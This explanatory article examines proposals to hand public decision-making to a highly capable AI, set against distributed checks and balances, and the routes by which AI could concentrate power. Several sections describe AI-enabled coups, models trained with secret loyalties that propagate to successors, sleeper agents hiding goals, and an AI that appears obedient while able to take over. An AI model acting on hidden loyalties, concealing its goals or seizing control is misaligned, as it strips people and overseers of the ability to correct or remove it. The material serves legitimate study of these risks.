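# Distributed decision-making or government by the most capable AI

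## What handing governance to an AI would mean

Handover is the voluntary transfer of final authority over public decisions to an AI system. Its supporters, whose view is called handoverism, argue that if an AI can govern better than any person or parliament, and if its goals match people's, then people should let it govern. Defenders of the opposing view, which is much older than AI, want power to stay divided among many people and institutions that can block, expose and remove one another. They trust no ruler with all of it and doubt that any ruler knows enough to use it well.

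Governing involves setting aims, making rules to serve them, applying the rules to particular cases, and enforcing them. In a drought, someone has to decide that households come before farms, write the water quotas, rule on the orchard owner who asks for an exemption, and fine whoever pumps too much. An AI could rule on exemptions while people do the rest. Setting aims differs in kind from the other jobs, since better information, such as a more accurate rainfall forecast, does not settle whether orchards matter more than lawns.

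Most constitutional states divide these jobs. A legislature sets the quotas, an agency applies them, a court hears the orchard owner's appeal, and voters can remove the legislature. In this arrangement, called distributed decision-making, several independent people or bodies share the power to decide, and none can decide everything alone. A check is the power of one body to block, review, expose or remove another. Independence matters because five committees that take orders from one party amount to one committee. An AI could hold one of the seats, so the choice between handover and distributed decision-making is not simply between machines and people.

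Alignment is the match between what an AI tries to do and what the people it serves want or would endorse. It is separate from ability. The most capable AI, meaning the system that performs best across the tasks of governing, might write the best drought plan anyone has seen and still tilt it towards the company that built the system. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk first posted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it a little more broadly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Armed force is the last resort against a ruler who refuses to leave, and it would probably fail against a system that fits this definition. Bensinger and colleagues also think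 such a system is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, so the "if" in the handoverist argument is in dispute.

### A scale of delegation

Delegation means giving another party the power to decide within some scope, with or without the ability to take it back. People already routinely delegate to AI. The blog post *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an ordinary coding session, in which the AI makes decisions on its user's behalf as it works. This differs from handover in how final the AI's decisions are and whether anyone can undo the arrangement. The table sets out five positions, using the drought as the example.

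| Position of the AI | What it does in the drought | What people can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | Recommends a rationing plan | Ignore the plan |
| Official under a mandate | Sets and applies quotas within limits laid down in law | Overrule a decision, narrow the mandate, dismiss the AI |
| One veto player among several | Blocks plans it rejects, but cannot adopt one alone | Block its proposals in turn, or change the constitution |
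| Final authority, removable | Decides, with no appeal against any single decision | Remove the AI by a vote or some other procedure |
| Final authority, irremovable | Decides, including on who gets to decide | Only what the AI permits |

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before policy can change, such as a president who can refuse to sign a law or an upper house that can reject it. Handover in the strict sense starts at the fourth position. An AI with a veto can do a lot of harm by refusing, but it still needs the others in order to act.

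The fifth position differs from the fourth in revocability, meaning whether people can take authority back in practice as well as in law. A constitution might let the legislature dismiss the AI by a simple majority. But if the AI also runs the police and the payment system, and the engineers who once ran the reservoirs have retired, the legislature cannot use that right. The arrangement then belongs in the fifth row, even though its legal terms match the fourth.

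An AI that only advises still governs in effect if nobody can judge its advice. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". It also reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. In both cases, people would keep all their current offices but lose the ability to use them, with no formal transfer of power.

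The scale does not measure how much an AI would govern. An AI could hold irrevocable authority over air traffic alone, or revocable authority over everything. A full description of any proposal needs to include both the scope of the AI's authority and whether it could be revoked.

### Scott Alexander's five versions

Scott Alexander's essay "Against Against Handover", published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2026, did the most to set the terms of the debate. Alexander starts by separating two ideas that critics tend to conflate, successionism and handoverism. According to Parekh's newsletter (2026), Alexander uses "successionism" for the view that AI should succeed humans as ruler of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, which almost everyone in AI safety opposes. Handoverists put human interests first and think aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests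 best, a view Alexander finds plausible.

Parekh arranges Alexander's five versions of handover along a slider that starts at "Today: humans" and continues through Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

The last version has the clearest place on the scale, in the fifth row. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander supposes that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. Alexander would then rather let the AI choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and suggests prompting it to arrange the world as it sees fit. (*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), a hostile response, quotes the prompt with "universe" in place of "world".) Teslo reads Alexander as favouring this version, but adds "if I'm understanding it correctly". The AI might decide to hand power back to parliaments,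 but people would then govern by its permission. The safeguard in the quoted passage is the judgement, made before the transfer, that the AI is aligned. If that judgement is wrong, the prompt gives people no way to correct the mistake.

Parekh gives the other four by name only, so what follows is a reading of the names and could be wrong in the details.

"Kemalist AI" probably alludes to Turkey, where the army saw itself as guardian of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and later returned power to civilians. An AI on that model would leave daily politics to people and intervene when they crossed some line. It would resemble the veto player in the table's third row, but if it chose when to intervene and nobody could dismiss it, it would have final authority over whatever it guarded. The name could also refer to Atatürk's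 own one-party rule, under which he remade the country. That model would sit lower in the table. Parekh's slider supports the guardian reading, since it places "Kemalist AI" nearest to "Today: humans".

"President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI models, suggests an AI as head of the executive. Presidents have terms, and legislatures can impeach them. This arrangement would fit the second or third row if the courts and the legislature kept their powers, and the fourth if the president's word were final until the next election.

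"Parliament of Angels" suggests several AIs that deliberate and vote. Power would be divided among the AIs, but people might have no say. This would count as distributed decision-making only if the AIs were independent of one another, and several hundred copies of one model would not be.

The term "Night Watchman" comes from political theory, where a night-watchman state protects people against force, theft and fraud and leaves everything else alone. An AI in that role would have a narrow scope, but its authority would probably have to be irremovable, because it couldn't protect anyone from people who were able to remove it. So it likely belongs in the fifth row next to God, though it would have far less power over daily life.

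If these readings are roughly right, "handover" covers proposals that differ on whether people can change their minds afterwards, the most important point for safety. Someone could accept President Claude with impeachment intact and still reject the God proposal, and an argument against the God proposal may not apply to President Claude.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Alexander's title implies that there were already critics to answer, and more appeared within weeks. On 22 October Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI policy, gave a lecture at Harvard against the AI industry's "silent consensus", Ball's term for the belief that AI will surpass human intelligence and take growing control of companies and governing bodies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes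 Ball as saying, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball despises the consensus, and argued that its adherents have overestimated the speed of change. If they had been told five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, Ball argued, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is. Ball also accepted that this view could prove wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go. OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on 18 November, with a note that the views are the author's own.

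The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo published her essay on 11 November. It opens with an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee told Teslo this was "not my preferred outcome", but better than everyone dying. Teslo objects to the common optimistic vision, in which people live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. Teslo cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. The essay names *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, as the most concrete account of handover. Five days later the venture capitalist Bill Gurley urged everyone thinking about AI to learn the word "handoverism", in a post that had 136,000 views when Parekh copied it.

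The argument then turned to Anthropic. On 25 November, the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that many at the company think people ought to cede "some decision-making power" to AI once it is superintelligent. Rival executives disagreed, including Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta and had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". At a conference that month, Altman had called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security.

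On 4 December Mowshowitz argued that every alternative the critics offer is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence.

### What people said, and what others say they think

Amodei's denial and the Axios report do not flatly contradict each other. Axios reported a view about "some decision-making power", which could describe anything from the second row of the table to the fifth. The phrase "free will" came from the headline and from unnamed critics who warned of a slippery slope. Amodei denied the larger claim but could still believe the smaller one. In Castro's account, Amodei himself objected that the reporting confused an AI that governs society with one that carries out a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

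Most of the remarks that Mills collected fall on the modest side of that line. In February 2026 Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. He has also said there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. The remark that is hardest to describe as handing over only tasks comes from a 2024 essay, in which Amodei describes one possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. Deciding what deserves reward is setting an aim, which is governing. But Amodei offered this only as a possibility, and added that the criteria could derive from human values. According to a photo caption in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Amodei's denial did not address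 his previous remarks on the topic, though Castro reports that he pointed to earlier essays and interviews in favour of democratic oversight.

Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz finds it consistent with everything Amodei has said in public and calls the Axios framing uncharitable at best. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and even more so from the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders.

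The claim about Anthropic's staff is harder to assess. Mills attributes it to people familiar with internal discussions, who say that a consensus has developed "among some employees", though most employees could still disagree. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its reporting. A slide that is several years old and was made public in a lawsuit describes Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills calls it a product vision slide, while Mowshowitz traces it to a 2023 presentation on the company's safety policy and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. The slide shows that someone at Anthropic wrote the phrase, but it is weak evidence of a plan. Commercial rivalry also affects this dispute. Ball and Altman work for Anthropic's main competitor, and Amodei accused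 unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the big AI companies holds some version of handoverism, along with a higher share of people in core roles inside them. Williams repeats the number, but this adds no evidence, because both are citing one newcomer's estimate from conversations in one city. Ball told Axios that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that people don't always think it's good. That qualification weakens the claim considerably, because people can expect an AI to end up in charge without wanting it, or prefer that outcome only to extinction. Only someone who would choose AI rule over a decent alternative is a handoverist in the full sense, and Teslo's employee was not. Some researchers reject the label outright. Mowshowitz reports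 that Jan Leike has disavowed the silent consensus, and that Boaz Barak wants people to keep control of AI with the help of AI monitoring. Williams says handover is extremely unpopular among the general public.

A headcount would not settle whether handover is wise. Nor would showing that an AI makes better decisions than a cabinet, because people can repeal a bad drought plan the next year but may have no means of removing a ruler. The main danger is catastrophic power concentration: control over a society by one person, group or AI that is so complete and lasting that others can no longer contest it. Alexander's fifth version would create such control by design, though its supporters expect a good result and would not call it catastrophic. Distributed decision-making is not designed to create it, but could decay into it through a coup or through an AI that shifts from adviser to ruler while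 humans formally keep every office. Keeping power divided also has a drawback if the divided bodies decide more slowly, or worse, than the AI would have. The choice therefore depends on which arrangement makes an irreversible concentration of power less likely, and on how much that arrangement would reduce the quality of decisions.

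## How AI could concentrate power in few hands

Catastrophic power concentration means power over a whole society, not just an industry or an office, that is uncontested and lasting. More familiar forms of power lack at least one of these features. Britain's wartime government rationed food and told people where to work, but voters removed Winston Churchill in July 1945, before the war with Japan had ended. A company with a monopoly on cooking oil may face no competitor, but it controls only that market, and a legislature can break it up. Inequality can persist for centuries, but the rich may still disagree among themselves and be outnumbered at the polls. Dictatorships come closest, but dictators have had enemies abroad and do not live forever.

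*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) describes such concentration as a process in which an actor acquires power through AI, uses it to disempower most people, and then becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Hadshar uses a simpler test: whether a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. The world is a long way from that. Hadshar notes that although almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output.

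Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a leader controls the army, the courts, the press and the AI systems that run them, and 80 per cent of the public approves. This is strong government if an election could still remove the leader. Otherwise, the approval makes no difference, because people couldn't remove the leader if they changed their minds. Approval also means less when the leader controls the news.

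A benevolent AI that nobody can remove, as in Alexander's fifth version of handover, also meets all three conditions, however well it governs. Hadshar concedes that people who value political power only as protection against tyranny would not need it under a dictator who could permanently guarantee everyone's welfare. But the definition covers only the structure of power, so this case still fits the label, even though the label is somewhat loaded.

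A cartel of three AI companies could also concentrate power. The industry already has bottlenecks. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. None of these firms controls a society, and a government could fine or split up a cartel that merely fixed prices. That would be harder if the tax office, the police and the courts all ran on the cartel's systems and could not work for a week without them. The companies might still compete fiercely, but this does little for anyone else if no other firm can enter the market. Cartels tend to fall apart because each member can gain by cheating, so duration is the condition a cartel is least likely to meet.

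### Why rulers have needed other people

A president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to draft the order, technicians to shut down the opposition's broadcasts, and soldiers to surround the parliament. Paying them takes taxes from people who keep working. At every step people can refuse, stall, leak the plan or strike. Some soldiers and police stalled when South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024. Heads of state also depend on a small coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and company bosses similarly depend on their boards.

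This dependence offers limited protection. The Khmer Rouge had enough willing people to kill a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. A coup doesn't need many people either. Hadshar cites one by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and another by 10 soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Such small groups win by stopping everyone else from coordinating against them, often by making it look as if they have already won. Still, they needed the rest of the army to stand aside, and it could have refused.

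AI could end a ruler's need for officials, soldiers and taxpayers. Software could draft the orders, drones could surround a building, and automated businesses could supply the revenue. Soldiers may hesitate to act against a crowd that includes their relatives, but drones have no family ties to restrain them. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and each had to be recruited and kept willing to work, whereas the owner of an AI workforce can expand it by buying more computing power. Developers can train AI systems to refuse orders, but whoever controls the training can also remove that refusal, a power no general has over soldiers.

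The loss of taxpayers works more slowly. Some states that live off oil or diamonds treat their people badly, and a common explanation is that these governments do not depend on their citizens being productive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar puts oil's share of state revenue at about 30 per cent in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, which would be good news for today's democracies, or because 30 per cent is not very much. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right, and Hadshar expects that nearly all revenue will eventually come from AI, directly or indirectly, which is a higher share than oil provides in any of these countries.

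### Coups and hidden loyalties

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) argues that the people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that they could succeed even in established democracies. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey their personal orders instead of the constitution, and then cancel the next election. An outsider with much better hacking tools could take over the same systems or switch them off.

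One fair objection is that armies buy new technology slowly. Hadshar agrees that they often do, but finds this worrying, because an army that has never learned to vet AI might rush to adopt it once a rival does. Plotters would need to automate only part of the force if they also controlled what everyone else believed was happening. Hadshar accepts that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but that record surely depends partly on soldiers being people, so it is less reassuring if AI could replace them.

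A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. In a scenario from Forethought's summary of the coups report, a chief executive could tell the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successor, and eventually the models would reach the armed forces. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. These are proofs of concept, and Hadshar calls the existing examples very basic and easy to detect.

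We don't know whether auditors would detect more skillful tampering with an AI model. They could test the model in thousands of situations, inspect its internal workings, or search its training data for signs of tampering, but they may not get enough access. And if one company is far ahead, the only AI capable of checking its models may be another of its models.

### Losing influence without a coup

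Hadshar gives more weight than Davidson to routes in which nobody seizes power. People might slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work that gave it to them, a process known as gradual disempowerment. In Hadshar's scenario for the United States, elections continue. Small groups in the parties still choose the candidates, but they rely on biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so they choose candidates the companies like. Hardly anyone has a job, and voters pick whoever promises the best state handouts. They are getting richer and don't complain. A few oligarchs determine foreign policy, investment and much of what people believe.

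There is some precedent for losing power this way. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud points out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings became figureheads in a similar way. In those cases power moved from a few people to a larger group, but with AI the general public would lose power as the kings did.

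Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, objected that retired and unemployed people vote today even though they produce nothing, so political rights do not seem to depend on economic usefulness. Hadshar grants that values matter but doubts they are robust enough, particularly once AI produces much of what people read. The example of pensioners is also weaker than it looks, because they live among workers who expect to be pensioners one day and who can strike in the meantime. In a fully automated economy, nobody could strike. Hadshar expects governments to share out some of the new wealth, but people who live on handouts depend on the good intentions of whoever pays them.

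How likely this is depends a good deal on whether people would notice in time. Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now, stands to lose from extreme concentration and would fight it if they saw it coming. Competition between AI companies might also keep good models available to many people. But events could move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow, and the AI advisers people rely on to explain what is happening might favour the companies that built them. Hadshar calls this the least studied part of the problem.

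### Whether handover removes the danger

An AI could also take power for itself, with no human plotter. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes between handing off decisions and handing off trust. People hand off decisions when they let AIs decide, even if a human still formally approves the result. They hand off trust when they put AIs in a position where they could take over, and rely on them not to. Kokotajlo takes an example of handing off trust from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which thousands of copies of one model help to guard their company's network and design their own successor. The model appears obedient, but if it isn't, it may well end up controlling the world.

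Handover in the strict sense includes both. It gives an AI by consent the position that a hostile AI would have to reach by stealth or force, so an irreversible handover is itself an instance of the danger. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post thought the idea of handing off trust was too broad, since workers acting together could expropriate every shareholder, yet nobody says that shareholders have handed them trust. But copies of a single model might act together, which millions of separate workers rarely do.

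A supporter of handover can reply that a well-chosen AI ruler would block all the other routes to concentrated power, because no general or chief executive could overthrow it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants the transfer to happen only after strong evidence that the AIs are aligned and after trials on lower-stakes decisions. A reader of Forethought's newsletter, where the essay appeared, objected that companies and states can rewrite an AI's whole mind, which nobody can yet do to a person. Whoever controlled the governing AIs would capture every institution at once, even if power seemed to be spread across very large numbers of digital minds with political rights, as in one version of the proposal. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs under the influence of giant corporations or states presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and so wouldn't qualify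 for the handover. The reader responded that a company could make them virtuous, wait for the handover, and then change them.

An AI that has a good character when it is given power could still be edited later, and many people could be in a position to do it. A company's staff choose what to reward in training. The company owns the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and somebody else may own the data centre that holds them. The state can send police into the building, and hackers may be able to reach the weights remotely. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, asks whether what Amodei has called a "country of geniuses in a data center" would be ruled by the company that owns it or by the AI. The post argues that no single entity should be in charge, and that a model's good personality is no substitute for the democratic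 process.

If a few people can alter the governing AI, they hold the power, and if nobody can, the AI holds it. The remaining possibility is to require several independent bodies to agree to any change, but then those bodies have final authority, and the arrangement is distributed decision-making with a very capable AI working under them. Handing government to an AI may guard against a human coup once the AI is secure from tampering, but it does so by preventing anyone from altering the AI.

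A temporary handover would be less dangerous than a permanent one, although the AIs would still decide whether to hand power back. The essay *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) suggests that they might, for instance because they found that they couldn't make themselves trustworthy at the next level of ability. It argues that this is likely enough that people should not dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

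### A human usurper or an AI one

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can watch their behaviour far more closely than any society watches its members.

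The comparison should be between the kind of human and the kind of AI that would seize power, rather than between averages, because an average person doesn't seize a country. People willing to do it are probably very narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic. Some might also be sadistic or vengeful, traits Davidson thinks are less likely in an AI. An AI takeover would mean that training had failed in some way. Little is known about the values future AI systems will have, so those values could vary widely, and the systems that seize power could have some of the worst. Davidson replies that seizing power would mainly show that an AI's obedience training had failed, and that its other values might still be fairly good.

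Davidson also raises a serious doubt about the note's argument. Future systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks such as programming, where they are rewarded for completing the task, not for kindness. Commenters on the forum LessWrong press this point in response to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One accepts Davidson's conclusion if alignment is easy but rejects it if alignment is hard, and expects reward-driven training to make it hard. Another argues that almost no competent human wants humanity extinct, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals might cause extinction as a side effect. A third is less sure about humans, because past conquerors needed other people, and one who could replace them with more agreeable AIs might kill nearly everyone. A reply to this argued that, beyond physical comfort, most of what people want is something from other people,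 and that things can still improve while any humans survive.

A human tyrant might be crueller than an AI one, but an AI whose goals have gone wrong seems more likely to cause extinction, which rules out any recovery. This comparison doesn't apply to an AI that people choose to put in power. Such an AI has not shown itself willing to seize power, so the reasons for expecting an AI usurper to be worse than average don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to an elected president.

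### One secure ruler or many rivals

In August 2026 the AI safety writer Seth Herd defended the unpopular idea that one person with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals might be a decent ruler. He made the argument in Herd and cousin_it (2026), *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a debate in which both writers revised their statements in response to each other for about ten rounds. Herd starts from the claim that most people wish others more good than ill. He argues that power has corrupted rulers because it has never been secure. They had to fight for it and feared losing it, sometimes along with their lives and their families. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not have that fear, could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and would have an AI to tell them the truth. Herd thinks such a person would probably improve over decades.

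This argument deserves to be taken seriously, partly because the history people usually cite against it does come from rulers who were afraid or short of money. But a ruler who is safe from overthrow could still be anxious. One commenter observed that many physically safe people still worry about what others think of them, and a dictator who felt that way might try to manage everyone's opinions. Herd agreed that this was a concern, though a much milder one than fear of torture. Another commenter doubted that comfort improves anybody, since people often grow through hardship they didn't choose, and a ruler could avoid all of it.

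Cousin_it's main counterexample is Leopold II of Belgium, who was good to Belgians while being horrible to the Congolese, over whom his power was far less accountable. Herd replies to cases like this that a ruler with superintelligence would have no need to exploit anyone. Cousin_it is not reassured, because the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans and it still went badly for them. Their land was worth having, so the example doesn't quite refute Herd, but it does show that people aren't safe just because the powerful have no use for them. Cousin_it also doubts that the AI would be honest, since rulers like yes-men and could ask for an AI that agreed with them.

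Herd estimates a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a ruler drawn from the people most likely to gain control would be truly horrible, and stresses how uncertain this is. Even 1 per cent is a large risk for a mistake that nobody could correct, and the security that is supposed to make the ruler kind would also prevent anyone from correcting it. Herd also argues that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, and the ruler would have to win that competition first.

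The case for a single ruler depends heavily on what it is compared with. Herd compares it with a world where very many people own AI that can invent weapons and build still stronger AI. Defence would then have to succeed against every new kind of attack. Cousin_it expects defence to keep up, since other people's AIs would be inventing cures and shooting down drones, but admits that this is not certain. If Herd is right about the weapons, that is a strong reason not to give everyone such a system, but a much weaker reason to give one person sole command of it. Courts, legislatures and several independent operators could share control over a few closely guarded systems. Another commenter proposed a similar arrangement, with broad access to AI under restrictions set more democratically. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, and much better still if a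 democratic process directed it. Herd and Cousin_it would both prefer that nobody built an obedient superintelligence.

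## The case for letting the most capable AI govern

In Book VI of the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship. The shipowner, who stands for the people, is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but a little deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has studied navigation, and they drug the owner or get him drunk to take control. They call the one man who understands winds and stars a useless stargazer. Plato argues that cities treat philosophers the same way, and that philosophers ought to rule.

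Handoverists put an AI in the navigator's place. At its strongest, their argument has five premises:

1. Government is a service, and people should judge it by its results.
2. An AI that is more capable than people in general would also govern better than they do.
3. Developers could align such an AI.
4. People could verify that it was aligned before they handed over power.
5. Every alternative would turn out worse or would not last.

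Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. But the fifth premise also affects how sure anyone needs to be of the rest. If the alternative is that everyone dies, even a one-in-three chance of a good ruler looks attractive. The AI company employee in Teslo's essay holds roughly this position.

### Judging government by results

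If human interests come first, as they do in Alexander's definition of handoverism, people could judge a government by its results, as patients judge a hospital. Patients want to recover, and few would insist on electing the surgeon. Likewise, people in a drought could judge a water plan by how many households had water and how many farms survived.

But Plato's comparison leaves out that citizens often disagree about what a good result would be, while patients mostly agree on what recovery is. The philosopher Renford Bambrough pointed out in 1956 that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but somebody else usually chooses it. Plato would have answered that philosophers know what is good, and so know the destination too. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, doubts that more information would lead people to agree, because they differ over which parts of an event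 need attention. One person sees a safety risk in a public controversy where another sees a civil rights issue.

A handoverist can reply that every government has to choose between contested aims, and that an AI could consult millions of people and weigh their answers more fairly than a party that depends on donors. That seems plausible, but it also supports an AI under a mandate, with people setting the aims. In Alexander's fifth version, the AI chooses the direction, and if people come to dislike the results, their judgement has no effect.

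Results can also hide a change in who makes the decisions. The French government has built an AI model to help its parliament consider amendments, according to *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, and 20 per cent of state-level legislative staff in the United States have reported using AI. The essay warns that if legislative offices use AI mainly to write down what party leaders or powerful interest groups want, legislators will give up their power to those leaders and groups. A count of amendments processed would not show this loss of power. Whether good results would give an AI a right to rule is a separate question.

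### From mathematics to judgement

The evidence for the second premise is strongest where answers can be checked. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*.

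METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines it as how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. The model itself may be much faster. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. These are largely software tasks, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the original chart often imply that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

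Models do worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is probably part of the reason. It needs a signal of success, which a good choice of research direction may not produce for years.

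*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses only the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Models then had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for experienced humans. In a rerun that November, two newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below it (Sarah Wang, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

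Random guessing would score 50 per cent on average, and with 92 pairs the score would typically fall within about five points of that. A score of 60 per cent is therefore only just distinguishable from guessing, and the ranking of the models may mean little. The gap between 60 and 77 is harder to explain by chance. But the test may also understate the models' ability, because it measures agreement with researchers, and a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points for disagreeing.

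*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some evidence against that excuse. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and the study compared them with what researchers published in 2026. In blind reviews, experts marked the AI proposals down most on expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests they were weak rather than ahead of their time, unless the reviewers had the same blind spots as their colleagues. In *rTaste* (2026), models proposed five cheap experiments to follow up a new paper, and other language models audited the proposals. About three in five from the larger models passed. The models were less good at judging their own proposals, and this weakness is relevant to governing because a ruler has to choose among options even when staff supply them.

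In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Governing includes both kinds of task. Finding tax fraud or scheduling hospital beds gives fairly quick feedback, and AI may soon do this work better than any ministry. A pension reform may take thirty years to show its effects, nobody can rerun those years under a different policy, and people will still disagree about whether it worked. If the gap comes from a lack of clear feedback, it should also appear in decisions like these, but that is an inference from research tasks, since none of these tests had a model govern. Nor do the tests compare models with actual ministers, who might well score below 77 per cent on an equivalent test in their own field. Even a model that forecast events better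 than people do would still have to decide how to respond to them.

Handoverists could accept all of this and say they mean future systems. A superintelligence would presumably have better political judgement than people too. But this makes the premise close to true by definition, so the Riemann proof no longer supports it. The practical risk is that people will see a system prove theorems and write software at a superhuman level and assume its judgement about pensions is equally good.

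### Capability and alignment

Plato thought that anyone who fully understood the good would pursue it, so a test of a ruler's knowledge was also a test of character. Many AI safety researchers reject that link. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If Bostrom is right, people can't infer an AI's aims from its ability to write a brilliant proof, and greater ability makes bad aims more dangerous. The case for government by AI would then support choosing the system whose aims people have more reason to trust, even if another system is more capable.

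Bensinger and colleagues think neither would be safe. They expect that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding would end in human extinction. Zhou's objection would hold even after an engineering breakthrough. He argues that perfect alignment is impossible because every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills. In his view, nobody has a "coherent extrapolated volition", a settled set of wishes they would arrive at if they knew more and thought for longer, so an AI could not carry one out. He also thinks any permanent peace between these wills would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

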